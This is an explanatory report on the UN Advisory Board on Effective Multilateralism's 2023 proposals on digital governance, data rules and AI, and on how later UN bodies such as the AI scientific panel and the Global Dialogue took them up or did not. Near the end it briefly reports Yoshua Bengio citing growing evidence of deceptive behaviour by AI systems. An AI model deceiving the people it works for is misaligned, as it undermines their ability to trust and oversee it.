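# The UN High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism: its 2023 proposals on digital technology, data and artificial intelligence

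## The Board, its report and where artificial intelligence appears in it

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the twelve-member High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism ("the Board") in March 2022 to suggest how governments could cooperate better on problems that no country can manage alone. Its members included former presidents and ministers, scholars and campaigners. Its one report, *A Breakthrough for People and Planet*, came out on 18 April 2023 and covers subjects including climate, finance, the Security Council and nuclear weapons. One of its six chapters deals with digital technology and data. The proposals on artificial intelligence (AI) are in a different chapter, on emerging risks, and take up roughly a page.

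### Mandate, members and standing

The Board goes back to the UN's seventy-fifth anniversary in 2020, when member states asked Guterres how they should respond to current and future challenges. In his answer, *Our Common Agenda* (2021), he promised to set up a board led by former heads of state and government. It would identify "global public goods", meaning things that benefit humanity as a whole and that no single state can manage, and propose better ways to govern them.

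The UN announced the Board's twelve members on 18 March 2022, in a press release titled *Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism* (2022). The release lists climate, global finance, peace, outer space, the digital space, major risks and the needs of future generations among the areas that need better governance. The digital space and major risks were thus separate items before the Board began writing its report, and they became separate chapters.

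The Board's terms of reference required it to identify the areas where governance most needed improving and to offer options. It had to consider existing institutions and laws, gaps, urgency, and fairness in global decision-making. Guterres also wanted it to heed his call for a more "networked" multilateralism that included companies, cities and civil society alongside states.

Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, President of Liberia from 2006 to 2018, and Stefan Löfven, Prime Minister of Sweden from 2014 to 2021, co-chaired the Board. Johnson Sirleaf had just finished co-chairing an independent panel on pandemic preparedness, whose report the Board cites in its health proposals. None of the Board's twelve biographies mentions AI. Nanjala Nyabola, a Kenyan writer and researcher, came closest to being a technology specialist. She directed Advox, the digital rights initiative of the media organisation Global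 Voices, and had written a book on how the internet was changing Kenyan politics. Ilona Szabó de Carvalho founded the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank that works on digital security, climate and crime. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former head of policy planning at the US State Department, runs the think tank New America and has written at length on networked governance, in which loose groupings of states and other actors pursue a shared goal without a formal hierarchy.

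Slaughter's ideas are the easiest to recognise in the report. The Board made "networked" one of its ten principles of effective multilateralism, and an endnote cites an essay she wrote with Gordon LaForge on opening up the international order. It is hard to tell how much of this is her influence, since Guterres had asked for networks from the start. Either way, the preference for networks made the Board unlikely to propose a large new AI agency. It wrote that the future of global governance did not lie in "heavy, bureaucratic bodies" and described what it wanted as "connective tissue" between knowledge of a risk and the people best placed to act on it.

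The United Nations University, the UN's own research institution, provided the secretariat through its Centre for Policy Research. David Passarelli and Adam Day led the work from January 2022, two months before the UN announced the members. The note introducing the co-chairs' *First Public Statement* on the Club de Madrid's website describes the Board as an independent advisory body, and it was independent in the sense that its members did not sit as delegates of their governments. However, according to the university's project page, *High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism* (2023), the centre researched and drafted the report, working closely with Guterres's executive office, which had commissioned it. The university's launch statement, *A New Blueprint Calls for Reinvigorated Global Governance*, also mentions a global public consultation and contributions to the secretariat's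 work from member states, academics, companies and young people.

The Board's recommendations were not binding, so governments could take up those they liked and ignore the rest. The Board also had no power to create an institution or open a negotiation. On the day the report came out, the ambassadors of Germany and Namibia, who were leading preparations for the coming summit, sent out an *Invitation to Member States to informal consultations* (2023). They asked governments which recommendations they would like to see "elaborated and discussed further", and gave each national delegation three minutes to speak.

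The United Nations University ran a follow-up project to build support for the recommendations, giving priority to those that governments seemed most likely to take up. Of the sixteen papers the university lists under the project, eight are about data and three are about AI.

### The Summit of the Future and the Global Digital Compact

The Board wrote its report for the Summit of the Future, which Guterres had proposed in 2021 so that world leaders could agree on how to update international cooperation. He first intended it for 2023, but it took place in New York on 22 and 23 September 2024. According to the UN's page on the *Summit of the Future*, leaders adopted a Pact for the Future there, together with a Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that Guterres had also proposed in 2021.

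More than ten states objected to the draft compact under the "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless someone objects by a deadline, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*. Russia then submitted an amendment to the Pact for the Future as the summit opened.

In early 2023 the compact was still only a proposal, and the Board saw it as the way to achieve most of what it wanted on digital matters. It called on member states to act "through the Global Digital Compact" on a new digital commission, an international decade for data and a hub for sharing data in crises. On AI, it addressed the summit directly and mentioned the compact only as something to stay in line with. The eventual compact also covered AI. *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact, and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), a summary by the online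 repository SPIDER Hub, lists international AI governance among the compact's aims, along with closing digital divides and governing data fairly.

### Two chapters, two kinds of problem

The six chapters, which the Board called "shifts", cover trust in multilateralism, the environment and clean energy, global finance, digital and data governance, peace and prevention, and "anticipatory action" on current and emerging cross-border risks. The fourth is the digital chapter and the sixth is the risk chapter.

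The digital chapter mentions AI only once, in endnote 129, where the Board explained that "digital technologies" can mean social media and the internet as well as newer technologies such as AI, virtual reality and quantum computing. The note is attached to a sentence about corporations introducing technologies faster than states can build the institutions to manage them. The chapter's statements about digital technologies therefore apply to AI if read strictly, but it is hard to believe that anyone drafted them with AI in mind. Another endnote sums up the digital agenda of *Our Common Agenda* as five challenges (connectivity, fragmentation, data governance, human rights online and trust on the internet) and doesn't mention AI.

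The executive summary follows the same pattern, with AI under the sixth heading and absent from the fourth. The Board also mentions AI in one sentence of the chapter on peace, where it wanted the summit to adopt a broader definition of collective security that would acknowledge the risks from technologies "including artificial intelligence and cyberweaponry". Everything else on AI is in the risk chapter, which covers, in order, climate change as a threat to peace, pandemics and biological weapons, emerging technologies, and transnational organized crime. AI takes up nearly all of the part on emerging technologies, including a passage on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.

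The two chapters therefore use different vocabulary. In the digital chapter the Board wrote about a "just digital transition" and "digital poverty, inequality, and harms". It noted that 2.7 billion people were still offline, most of them in developing countries, and warned that a patchwork of national and regional rules would hurt low-income countries and marginalized communities most. The Board's concern in this chapter was that too few people share in digital technology and too few governments have the capacity to regulate it. It proposed remedies from development policy, such as connectivity, public capacity and common rules for data.

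In its chapter on risk, the Board wrote that the unregulated growth of "transformative" AI poses "massive – even existential – risks". It used "existential" sparingly, mainly for nuclear weapons and the state of the planet, so the word groups AI with those threats. The Board treated digital technology as a question of fairness and AI as a question of security and survival.

Each chapter occasionally takes up the other's concerns. In the digital chapter, the Board also proposed treating digital harms as threats to peace and security. It never defined the term, but used it for such things as disinformation, cyberattacks and internet shutdowns. In the risk chapter, it complained that low- and middle-income countries had little say in AI governance.

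The arrangement makes some sense. Like biological research, AI research can serve civilian or military ends and can move faster than international bodies do. The risk chapter is about such problems, and a government worried about catastrophe would look for AI there.

But discussing AI in the risk chapter and not in the digital chapter causes problems, most clearly over data. Developers train AI systems on data, so rules about who controls data, who may share it and for what purpose are partly rules about AI. The Board devoted half of its digital recommendations to data but did not make this connection. The report also gives little space to questions about AI that have little to do with catastrophe, such as whether an automated decision discriminates against a welfare claimant or who earns money from a poor country's data. These questions fit the concerns of the digital chapter, but that chapter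 does not discuss AI, and the risk chapter focuses on danger.

The Board gave no reason for dividing the subject this way. The most likely explanation is that the UN had listed the digital space and major risks separately when it announced the Board, and the drafters kept to that list. The report connects the two parts in one place, by putting its proposed dialogues on AI standards under the new digital commission from the fourth chapter, though that chapter's description of the commission does not mention AI.

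### Dates, and some institutions to keep apart

The text can be dated fairly closely from its endnotes, which record when the Board's staff last opened each web page. The dates run from 9 to 31 March 2023, and from 14 to 23 March for the pages on AI. The report was published on 18 April, before most of that year's calls for international AI institutions, so the Board cannot have been responding to them. Its sources on AI come from earlier discussions of technical standards, of the ethics recommendation that the 193 members of UNESCO (the UN's cultural and scientific agency) adopted in November 2021, and of long-running arms-control talks on autonomous weapons. The Board named no AI company or model. It raised existential risk from AI twice in the risk chapter, once in describing the problem and once in suggesting a fund for research on such risks, but did not explain how such a catastrophe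 might happen.

People who propose new institutions for AI often cite two older ones. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science for governments and has no enforcement powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets nuclear standards and inspects whether states comply with their obligations. The Board leaned towards the IPCC model. In the digital chapter, it argued that a climate movement would be "inconceivable" without the IPCC's reports and that nobody was doing similar work on digital technology. In the risk chapter, it suggested the IPCC as a model for a body to monitor global health. The Board praised the IAEA in one sentence of its discussion of nuclear weapons, as showing that a coherent, evidence-based approach can deliver results, but did not connect it with AI.

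The Board is also easy to confuse with two other UN groups that have similar names. In October 2023, six months after the Board reported, the UN formed a High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence ("the Advisory Body on AI"). That group dealt only with AI, whereas the Board covered the entire multilateral system. Jayati Ghosh, an economist on the Board, also sat on the other group, the High-level Advisory Board on Economic and Social Affairs.

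## The digital chapter: a global commission, digital harms and rules for data

The Board wanted governments to use the Summit of the Future to close what it called the "digital governance gap". It also sent the chapter separately, under the title *Digital and Data Governance* (2023), to a UN expert meeting on e-commerce in Geneva in May 2023. The proposals reached trade and development officials there three weeks after the report came out.

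### Fragmented rules and no lead forum

The Board's main complaint was the patchwork of national and regional rules. It cited a count by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, which found data protection and privacy laws in 137 of 194 countries, and called this a symptom of political and economic fragmentation. The count is weak evidence of fragmentation, because it would be the same if all 137 laws were identical. The other 57 countries had no such law, which is a different problem. The Board also claimed that fragmentation would hurt low-income countries most, citing an International Monetary Fund article about trade, debt and climate policy.

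The worry is still reasonable, because a small Kenyan company often can't pay lawyers to learn the rules of every market it enters, as a large American one can. To address this, the Board proposed "convergence over uniformity", in which countries would move towards common standards and core values without adopting a single set of rules.

The Board also thought that no institution was in charge of digital governance. Governments discussed state conduct in cyberspace in UN expert and working groups. The Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting open to anyone, debated internet policy but took no decisions. Another yearly forum followed up the World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. None of these bodies set an agenda for the rest or produced an objective account of how digitalization affected people. The Board also judged that national regulators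 were behind the technology companies and that the multilateral system was even further behind.

Later figures support the chapter's concern about inequality. When governments reviewed the results of the World Summit on the Information Society in December 2025, they noted in the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) that 94 per cent of people in high-income countries used the internet, compared with 23 per cent in low-income countries.

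### The Digitalization Commission

The Board proposed a Global Commission on Just and Sustainable Digitalization (the "Digitalization Commission"). It would set norms and agendas on human rights online, data governance, and inclusive and sustainable digitalization, including universal connectivity. Under its "knowledge function", it would regularly publish reports assessing the state of research into digital development, how to define and measure digital harms, and how people can take part online fairly and safely. The Board's chapter on risk would also make the Commission responsible for dialogues on AI standards.

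The Board modelled the proposed commission's norm-setting role on the UN Commission on the Status of Women, which has worked on standards and treaties for more than seventy years and helped to bring about the main convention on discrimination against women. The assessments would follow the IPCC. Only governments are members of these two bodies, but the Board wanted the new one to "innovate beyond traditional State-only membership" by including companies and civil society. An endnote describes the IPCC process as multi-stakeholder, which overstates the role of non-governmental participants. Scientists write the reports, but governments approve the summaries line by line.

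Having one body debate norms and oversee the measurement of harms also creates a problem that the IPCC mostly avoids, because governments negotiate climate treaties elsewhere. The same members of the Digitalization Commission would do both, and some might be companies whose products caused the harms. The Board may have been leaving this problem to the people who would design the Commission, since it wanted the tasks settled before the structure. It asked governments to use the Global Digital Compact to set up a multi-stakeholder task force. By the World Summit's annual forum in 2025, the task force would write terms of reference, which had to specify who would decide what. The Board cited one useful precedent, a General Assembly meeting on cities in April 2022, where governments had half the programme and local authorities, businesses and others had the rest.

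The Commission would have had its own members, agenda and reports, so it is hard to accept the Board's claim that it was not adding an institution to "an already cluttered landscape". The Commission could have reduced the clutter only if other bodies had closed or handed over work. The Board named one candidate for merging, the Internet Governance Forum, but wrote only of "possibly integrating" the Forum's activities. It also wanted to consolidate the work of UNCTAD, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN Development Programme and the UN human rights office. These organisations report to other bodies, and the Board did not propose giving the Commission any power over them.

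An existing UN commission also already had a remit covering much of this. The Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) follows up on the World Summit and reports through the UN's Economic and Social Council. The Board cited a CSTD working group in an endnote on why digital cooperation had been slow, but did not name the CSTD among the bodies to build on. The omission looks odd now because governments later asked the CSTD to discuss data governance.

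Governments did not take up the Digitalization Commission. The Global Digital Compact does not provide for one, and the General Assembly did not mention it in the parts of its December 2025 review that cover internet governance and the World Summit's institutions. It is therefore unlikely that anyone formed the task force. Governments made the Internet Governance Forum a permanent UN forum instead of folding it into something larger, kept its secretariat in the UN's economic and social department and asked Guterres for a plan to fund it. They also kept the World Summit's separate annual forum.

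The Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* welcomed the Forum's permanent mandate as "a significant victory" for the model in which companies, engineers and civil society share in running the internet. CircleID's *Internet governance in 2026* was less enthusiastic, arguing that the Forum has gained permanence without authority and increasingly serves as a place for dialogue and legitimation while others set agendas and take decisions. The Board made the same complaint in 2023, when it wrote that civil society could work on a rights agenda in such forums but had no authority to carry it out, and a permanent secretariat doesn't provide that authority.

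The review also did not settle who coordinates the rest. Global Partners Digital (2025), a digital rights organisation, had warned during the negotiations that there were no clear feedback loops between the World Summit bodies and the new ones that came out of the compact. Governments responded by asking an existing group of UN agencies for a joint road map "within existing mandates and resources", as quoted by the ITU (International Telecommunication Union). An informal strategy paper from early 2026 went further, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment January to March 2026* (2026), a bulletin from Germany's internet domain registry. It suggested attaching a multi-stakeholder advisory group to those agencies to bring outside views into negotiations between governments. Such a group would do part of the Digitalization Commission's job at much lower cost.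 Anything more ambitious may have to wait for the next full review, which is due in 2035 according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment October to December 2025*.

The UN's scientific panel on AI is a partial successor to the proposed assessment reports, as it covers only one technology. The General Assembly asked for a review of existing indicators for digital development as a whole, with results in 2027. In its passage on measurement, the Assembly addresses connectivity and digital development but does not ask anyone to define or measure digital harms.

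### Digital harms and the international courts

The Board thought the UN had responded to a surge in malicious digital incidents mainly by creating forums for discussion. It wanted member states to consider widening the mandates of the International Criminal Court and the International Court of Justice so that both could act on threats to peace and security "that emerge from digitalization". These threats included state-sponsored disinformation, long internet shutdowns, interference with another country's digital infrastructure, and hostile acts by non-state groups.

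The two courts do very different things, and the Board did not say which cases each would handle. For example, it did not say which court would deal with a government that pays for thousands of fake accounts to spread forged documents in a neighbouring country before an election.

At the International Court of Justice, only the neighbouring state could sue, and it could sue only the sponsoring state, not the contractor who ran the accounts or the platform that carried them. The court can already hear any dispute about international law, so widening the range of subjects it covers would add little. The neighbour would argue that the campaign broke the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. It would have to prove who was behind the accounts and that the campaign amounted to coercion, and lawyers disagree about whether lying to voters counts as coercion.

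The court can hear such a case only if the sponsoring state has consented to its jurisdiction, through a treaty or a general declaration. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom has such a declaration in force. Removing this requirement would mean amending the court's statute, which requires ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members. The General Assembly could ask the court for a non-binding opinion on disinformation without any treaty change, but the Board did not suggest this.

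The International Criminal Court tries individuals, so the defendants would be the officials who ordered the campaign. A member state or the Security Council could refer the case, or the prosecutor could ask the judges for permission to open one. The court can try only genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. The prosecutor could already act if the posts incited people to genocide, but prosecuting election lies would require an amendment to the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty. A member state could still shield its own officials from prosecution for the new crime by declining to accept the amendment. The governments most likely to run such campaigns would presumably decline, if they belonged to the court at all. China, Russia and the United States are not members.

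The Board wanted the courts to act on digital harms, but it left the definition of those harms to a Commission that did not exist yet. Criminal judges need a definition first, because people must be able to know in advance what is a crime. A loose definition would also be dangerous, because governments that jail their critics often accuse them of spreading false information, and an international crime of disinformation would help them justify these charges.

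The International Criminal Court's prosecutor has been more cautious. The office's policy on cyber-enabled crimes, released in draft in March 2025, treats computers as a means of committing crimes already in the Rome Statute and leaves ordinary cybercrime to national authorities. A wartime attack that shuts down a hospital's systems might qualify as one of those crimes, but most of the Board's examples would not, at least in peacetime.

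The UN working group on cybersecurity was one of the forums that the Board wanted to go beyond. It finished its work in 2025 by creating another forum for governments to talk, a permanent "global mechanism" on responsible state behaviour, according to IISD, a think tank based in Canada. The group agreed on this by consensus, a notable achievement that year.

There is also a new UN convention against cybercrime, but it works through national law and police cooperation. By June 2026 it had 77 signatories and only three ratifications, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment June 2026* (2026). States were already discussing an additional protocol that could make it an offence to spread unlawful content online, which illustrates the danger of loose definitions. Russia submitted a draft, and the United States opposed having one at all.

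In the December 2025 review, governments stressed the importance of refraining from internet shutdowns and promised to cooperate more closely against disinformation. They did not give either task to an international court in those passages.

The Board's other request, better training for judges, was more modest and more useful. It compared digital disputes with environmental ones, for which international lenders had already funded judicial training in Asia and the Pacific, and asked governments to fund similar training for digital cases, especially in developing countries. This would require money and teachers but no treaty. The Board also pointed to regional courts, citing litigation over internet shutdowns at the West African ECOWAS court. In 2020 that court found that Togo had violated freedom of expression by cutting off the internet during protests. Rights groups and a journalist brought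 the case, which they could not have done at either of the courts in The Hague.

### A decade, a compact and a hub for data

The rest of the chapter covers data. The Board argued that the wealth and safety of nations might depend on using data fairly and safely, and noted that most of the environmental indicators for the UN's development goals could not be measured for lack of data.

Governments would start by declaring an International Decade for Data. As the decade's first milestone, a group from governments, companies and civil society would draft principles for a Global Data Compact, which member states could adopt before the end of 2030. The principles would give people and businesses more control over data about them, balance privacy against access, and improve data sharing between states and the UN. The people the data describe would have a say in the drafting.

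The Global Data Compact would not be binding, though it might later serve as the blueprint for a treaty. The Board modelled it on the UN's 2018 compact on migration and cited an article about that agreement whose title includes the question "Non-binding and therefore irrelevant?" The migration compact brought scattered commitments together in one text, but the United States, Hungary and three other countries voted against it, which suggests that governments do not treat non-binding texts as harmless.

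The "data impact hub" was a more practical idea. After an earthquake, mobile phone records can show relief agencies where people have fled, but without a prior arrangement, the phone company, its regulator and the UN must negotiate access while people wait for help. Under the Board's plan, the company would have joined a network of "data first responders" and agreed in advance on what it would share and with what safeguards. However, the same records can identify individuals, and a government fighting a rebellion would want them. The Board called for "pre-authorized safeguards for limited data transfers" but did not say who would check that recipients followed them.

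Finally, the Board asked UN agencies, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to adopt explicit policies protecting their research from political influence, and to fund that research properly. The Board gave no example of interference, but the World Bank had scrapped its *Doing Business* rankings in 2021 after investigators found that staff had altered data under pressure from senior managers.

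The Global Digital Compact makes data governance one of its five objectives. In it, governments promised to increase funding for statistics and to improve open data for disaster warnings and crisis response, which serves some of the same purposes as the Board's hub. They did not launch a decade for data, plan a separate data compact or set up a network of companies ready to provide data. In September 2026 the UN opened the UN System Data Commons, a platform that brings together data and statistics from across the organisation, according to the UN Economic Commission for Africa's *New UN system platform puts millions of data points at users' fingertips* (2026). The platform should make published figures easier to find, but aid workers would still have to ask phone companies for the previous night's phone records.

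The closest match to the Board's plans is a working group on data governance, which the compact required the CSTD to create. Under the CSTD's *Terms of Reference* (2025), only half of the group's 54 members represent governments, so on this one subject the UN did go beyond state-only membership. According to UNCTAD, the group may recommend basic principles, ways to make national and international data systems work together, ways to share the benefits of data, and options for moving data safely across borders. The Board's drafting group would have covered many of the same topics, but it would have written a text for governments to adopt by a set date, whereas the working group must submit a progress report to the General Assembly.

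Even that has taken longer than planned. In March 2025 the CSTD secretariat drew up a timetable with at most five meetings and a report before 10 September 2026. Muhammadou Kah, the group's vice-chair, described its work as steady in the *Progress Report by the Vice-Chair of the Working Group on Data Governance* (2025). But the members didn't discuss a first full draft until their sixth meeting, in June 2026. DENIC reported afterwards that the text was at a very early stage, that the members were far from consensus and that a final draft was due on 31 August. UNCTAD scheduled two more meetings to prepare the report, one in September and one on 4 and 5 November. The group's rules allow the report to record differences between members, according to Digital Watch's *Decoding the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance online series* (2025), which makes a report more likely but a common set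 of principles less likely.

Part of the disagreement is over who should control data. The Board wanted to give individuals and enterprises more control over data. Anita Gurumurthy, a member of the working group from the Indian organisation IT for Change, argued in *Critical Concerns on Data Governance and Development* (2026) for collective rights in data. In a brief for the group, the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data made the related argument that individual consent cannot govern the value and harm that arise when developers combine many people's data to train AI. For example, one farmer's crop records are worth almost nothing and withholding them changes nothing, but a cooperative that held the records of a whole region could bargain over their use.

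The brief also raises problems that the Board missed when it kept AI out of its digital chapter. Removing personal data from a trained model may be difficult or impossible, so a right to have data deleted offers less protection after training. Companies may also move training to countries with the weakest privacy laws. The brief quotes the working group's own draft, which acknowledges that AI systems depend on the quality and provenance of data. The partnership's position on uniform rules, though, was close to the Board's. The partnership wanted common technical standards but warned that a single set of rules for data flows could deepen existing inequalities.

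## The AI proposals: common standards, autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

The Board warned of "existential" risks from "transformative" AI but did not say which systems count as transformative. It found five faults in existing efforts by governments and regional bodies. Standards and approaches differed seriously from region to region. Low- and middle-income countries had no meaningful part in setting them. The work was so slow that the international system was far behind the private sector. States and armed groups could put the same technology to military use. People working on development goals and climate often ignored the implications of new technologies for peace and security.

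Of the five faults the Board lists, military misuse is more a property of the technology than a fault in anyone's rules, and the last applies to the Board itself, which kept AI out of its digital chapter. The list also does little to explain the word "existential", since most of the faults would be worth correcting even if AI posed no threat to human survival. The Board could have argued that a developer can escape one country's strict safety rules by moving to a neighbour without them, and that an accident with a powerful enough system would harm both countries.

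### A timeline for a global architecture

The Board wanted the Summit of the Future to commit to "agreeing on a timeline" for a global architecture covering the design, development and use of AI. Leaders would not have had to adopt the architecture or even an outline of it.

Governments, companies and civil society would then hold a series of dialogues under the Digitalization Commission. A scientific advisory board that Guterres planned to set up would report regularly on how AI was changing, and the Commission would use those reports in its assessments. The dialogues would produce a set of definitions and standards for identifying and reducing global AI risks. The Board said the process could also be linked to a fund for research and preparedness on existential risk.

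The Board proposed building the standards on existing work, namely UNESCO's ethics recommendation and that of a joint committee of ISO and the IEC, the two main international bodies for technical standards. The committee's standards are voluntary and mostly help an organisation define its terms and manage its risks. A company could follow them and still release a dangerous model, because they set no common level of danger at which it would have to stop. The Board recognised that more was needed and asked for additional standards to strengthen safety and responsibility among "AI practitioners". However, an endnote defines practitioners as regulators, developers, funders and other public and private parties, a group so broad that it would be hard to hold any of them responsible.

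The proposal is about a timeline but contains no date. The Board also did not propose obligations on developers, a way to check whether anyone was following the standards, or a budget, and it did not say who would pay into the fund. The process depended on the Digitalization Commission, which governments never created. The Board may have thought governments would accept a timeline because it committed them to so little.

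### The University's technical note

The United Nations University's policy centre (UNU-CPR), which had drafted the Board's report, tried to add detail to its proposals. In July 2023 it held a workshop with more than thirty academics and UN specialists (UNU-CPR, *Global Architecture of AI*). *Addressing the Challenges of Creating a Global AI Architecture* (Ndior, 2023), a paper prepared for the workshop, defended the Digitalization Commission, arguing that a body with a broad remit could adapt as technologies changed. It also called for long-term monitoring of companies and other participants, which the Board had left out.

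The main result was a technical note, *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence*, by Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues (2023), which the university published on 17 October. They examined the IPCC, the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets rules for air travel, to see which parts of each might be useful for AI, and identified thirteen "building blocks".

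The most important proposal was a framework convention, a binding treaty that lays down principles and leaves the details to later agreements. It would start from UNESCO's recommendation, and the later agreements could cover matters such as hardware, labour and open-source technology. Scientists would assess the state of AI. An assembly of all member states would meet every one to three years and elect a governing council, which would approve recommendations from a technical commission. Regional commissions would help countries carry out the rules, and a human rights mechanism might receive complaints.

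Fournier-Tombs and colleagues wrote that a new body was not the only way forward. But if governments had put all thirteen pieces together, they would have built the kind of "heavy, bureaucratic" institution that the Board had warned against. The note also went further than the Board by proposing a treaty, when the Board had asked only for standards. Yet the thirteen pieces do not include inspectors, the IAEA's best-known feature. The convention would have "monitoring mechanisms", but the note does not explain what anyone would monitor or who would give them access.

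The note ends with four decisions for the Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres was then assembling. One is how to regulate a technology that keeps changing. The note proposes keeping the convention stable while working groups revise the standards under it, although many people thought that rules could stay flexible only if they were broad and non-binding. It also proposes assessing the science at least once a year, whereas the IPCC takes more than five years.

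Fournier-Tombs and colleagues wanted companies to contribute to the negotiations but not to vote, because companies, unlike governments, are not accountable to citizens. This is clearer than the Board's plan for the Digitalization Commission, which left open who would decide what.

The advisers would also have to decide how to connect global rules with national and regional ones, and which AI systems to cover. The European Union's draft AI Act sorted uses of AI by risk, banning some and regulating others. Critics, including feminist organisations, argued that the risk depends on who is exposed to it. For example, a face-recognition error might delay one traveller by ten minutes but get a refugee detained. The note left this question open, along with whether to cover military AI. Some people wanted to leave military uses to the disarmament talks, and others thought this would be a mistake.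 The note suggested separate but overlapping bodies as a possible compromise.

The note contains almost nothing about existential risk. Its examples are mainly bias, surveillance, disinformation, autonomous weapons and badly paid data labellers, and the proposed fund appears only in a footnote that quotes the Board.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments promised to create an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. They also asked for options to finance AI capacity in developing countries. They did not set a timeline for a global architecture or provide for a fund on existential risk.

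The General Assembly set up both bodies by consensus in August 2025, through resolution 79/325, and limited them to non-military AI. But the United States came out against the project in the Security Council the day before the UN launched the dialogue that September, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

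The panel has forty members and first met in March 2026. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. It must produce a report every year and can also issue shorter briefs. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, described the bargaining in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies, but four of its members work mainly for American ones.

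Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not say how the UN's AI panel would settle its own procedures. At the IPCC, all member governments decide the rules on conflicts of interest and report approval. This slows the IPCC down but makes it harder for governments to disown the results. The AI panel works faster, but governments can disown its results more easily.

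The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, in about three months and released it on 1 July 2026. The report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, the economy, human rights and child safety. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear. In a press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems. He said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". The Board gave a similar warning in 2023 but, unlike Bengio, did not give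 a reason for it.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, chaired by diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars on EJIL:Talk!, puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. The co-chairs' summary gives lower figures of more than 3,000 people and 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. By either count, the meeting partly addressed the exclusion of poorer countries, which the Board had complained of. But it did not change who has the technology. Advanced chips and computing power remain concentrated mainly in the United States and China, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

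Agreement was harder to find. Scholars in EJIL:Talk! pointed out that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted to ground AI governance in human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights at all. They found very little in the statements about where governments might keep AI from endangering peace and security. They thought the dialogue could deliver commitments on only one recurring theme, access to AI. The next meeting is in New York in May 2027.

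The Board had asked for dialogues that would produce definitions and standards, but the Geneva meeting produced a chairs' summary. Governments also confined the panel and the dialogue to non-military AI, which kept the separation between development and security that the Board had listed as one of the five faults it identified.

The Board may have influenced these two institutions, since it had proposed regular scientific reports and UN dialogues open to companies and civil society. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues thanked, among others, Amandeep Gill, Guterres's technology envoy, and two members of Guterres's executive office for attending their workshop and commenting on the note. Senior officials therefore very likely knew of the proposal while governments were preparing the compact.

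But knowing about a proposal doesn't mean acting on it. The ideas that the Board shares with the new institutions were common at the time, and the technical note lists IPCC-style assessments among those already in circulation. The United Nations (2026) traces the dialogue to the compact and to resolution 79/325. The Advisory Body on AI is a much closer source than the Board, because it recommended a panel and a dialogue shortly before governments adopted the compact. Guterres did create the scientific advisory board in 2023, with Bengio as a member, but governments gave the job of assessing AI to a new panel. If the Board had been a strong influence, some of its more unusual ideas, such as the timeline, the Digitalization Commission or the fund for existential risk, should have survived, but none did.

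### Autonomous weapons: a deadline in Geneva

The Board's proposal on lethal autonomous weapons was more precise. Governments had discussed these weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The Board wrote that the laws of war already applied to such weapons and that there was broad consensus on keeping them under human control, but that the talks were deadlocked. It suggested that the Summit of the Future set a deadline for those talks to produce draft regulations, after which the General Assembly would take over.

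Moving to the Assembly would let governments start a negotiation by a vote, whereas the convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop it. In its chapter on peace, the Board also wanted the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva forum, to replace consensus with qualified majority voting.

The Board probably overestimated how much governments agreed on. An endnote refers to "broad consensus on the regulation" of autonomous weapons, which is hard to reconcile with a deadlock. Nearly every government can support human control if the term is left undefined. One might take it to mean that a soldier approves each target, while another might be satisfied if a commander chooses an area and a time and lets the weapon find radar stations by itself.

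Leaders at the summit called for urgent progress in the existing talks but set no deadline. The convention's members had already set one in November 2023, when they asked their expert group to work out the elements of an agreement in time for a review conference in late 2026. In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on these weapons, with 152 votes in favour, and asked Guterres to collect governments' views. A year later, 166 governments voted for a resolution that led to consultations in New York in May 2025. These supplemented the Geneva forum with further discussions, not treaty negotiations.

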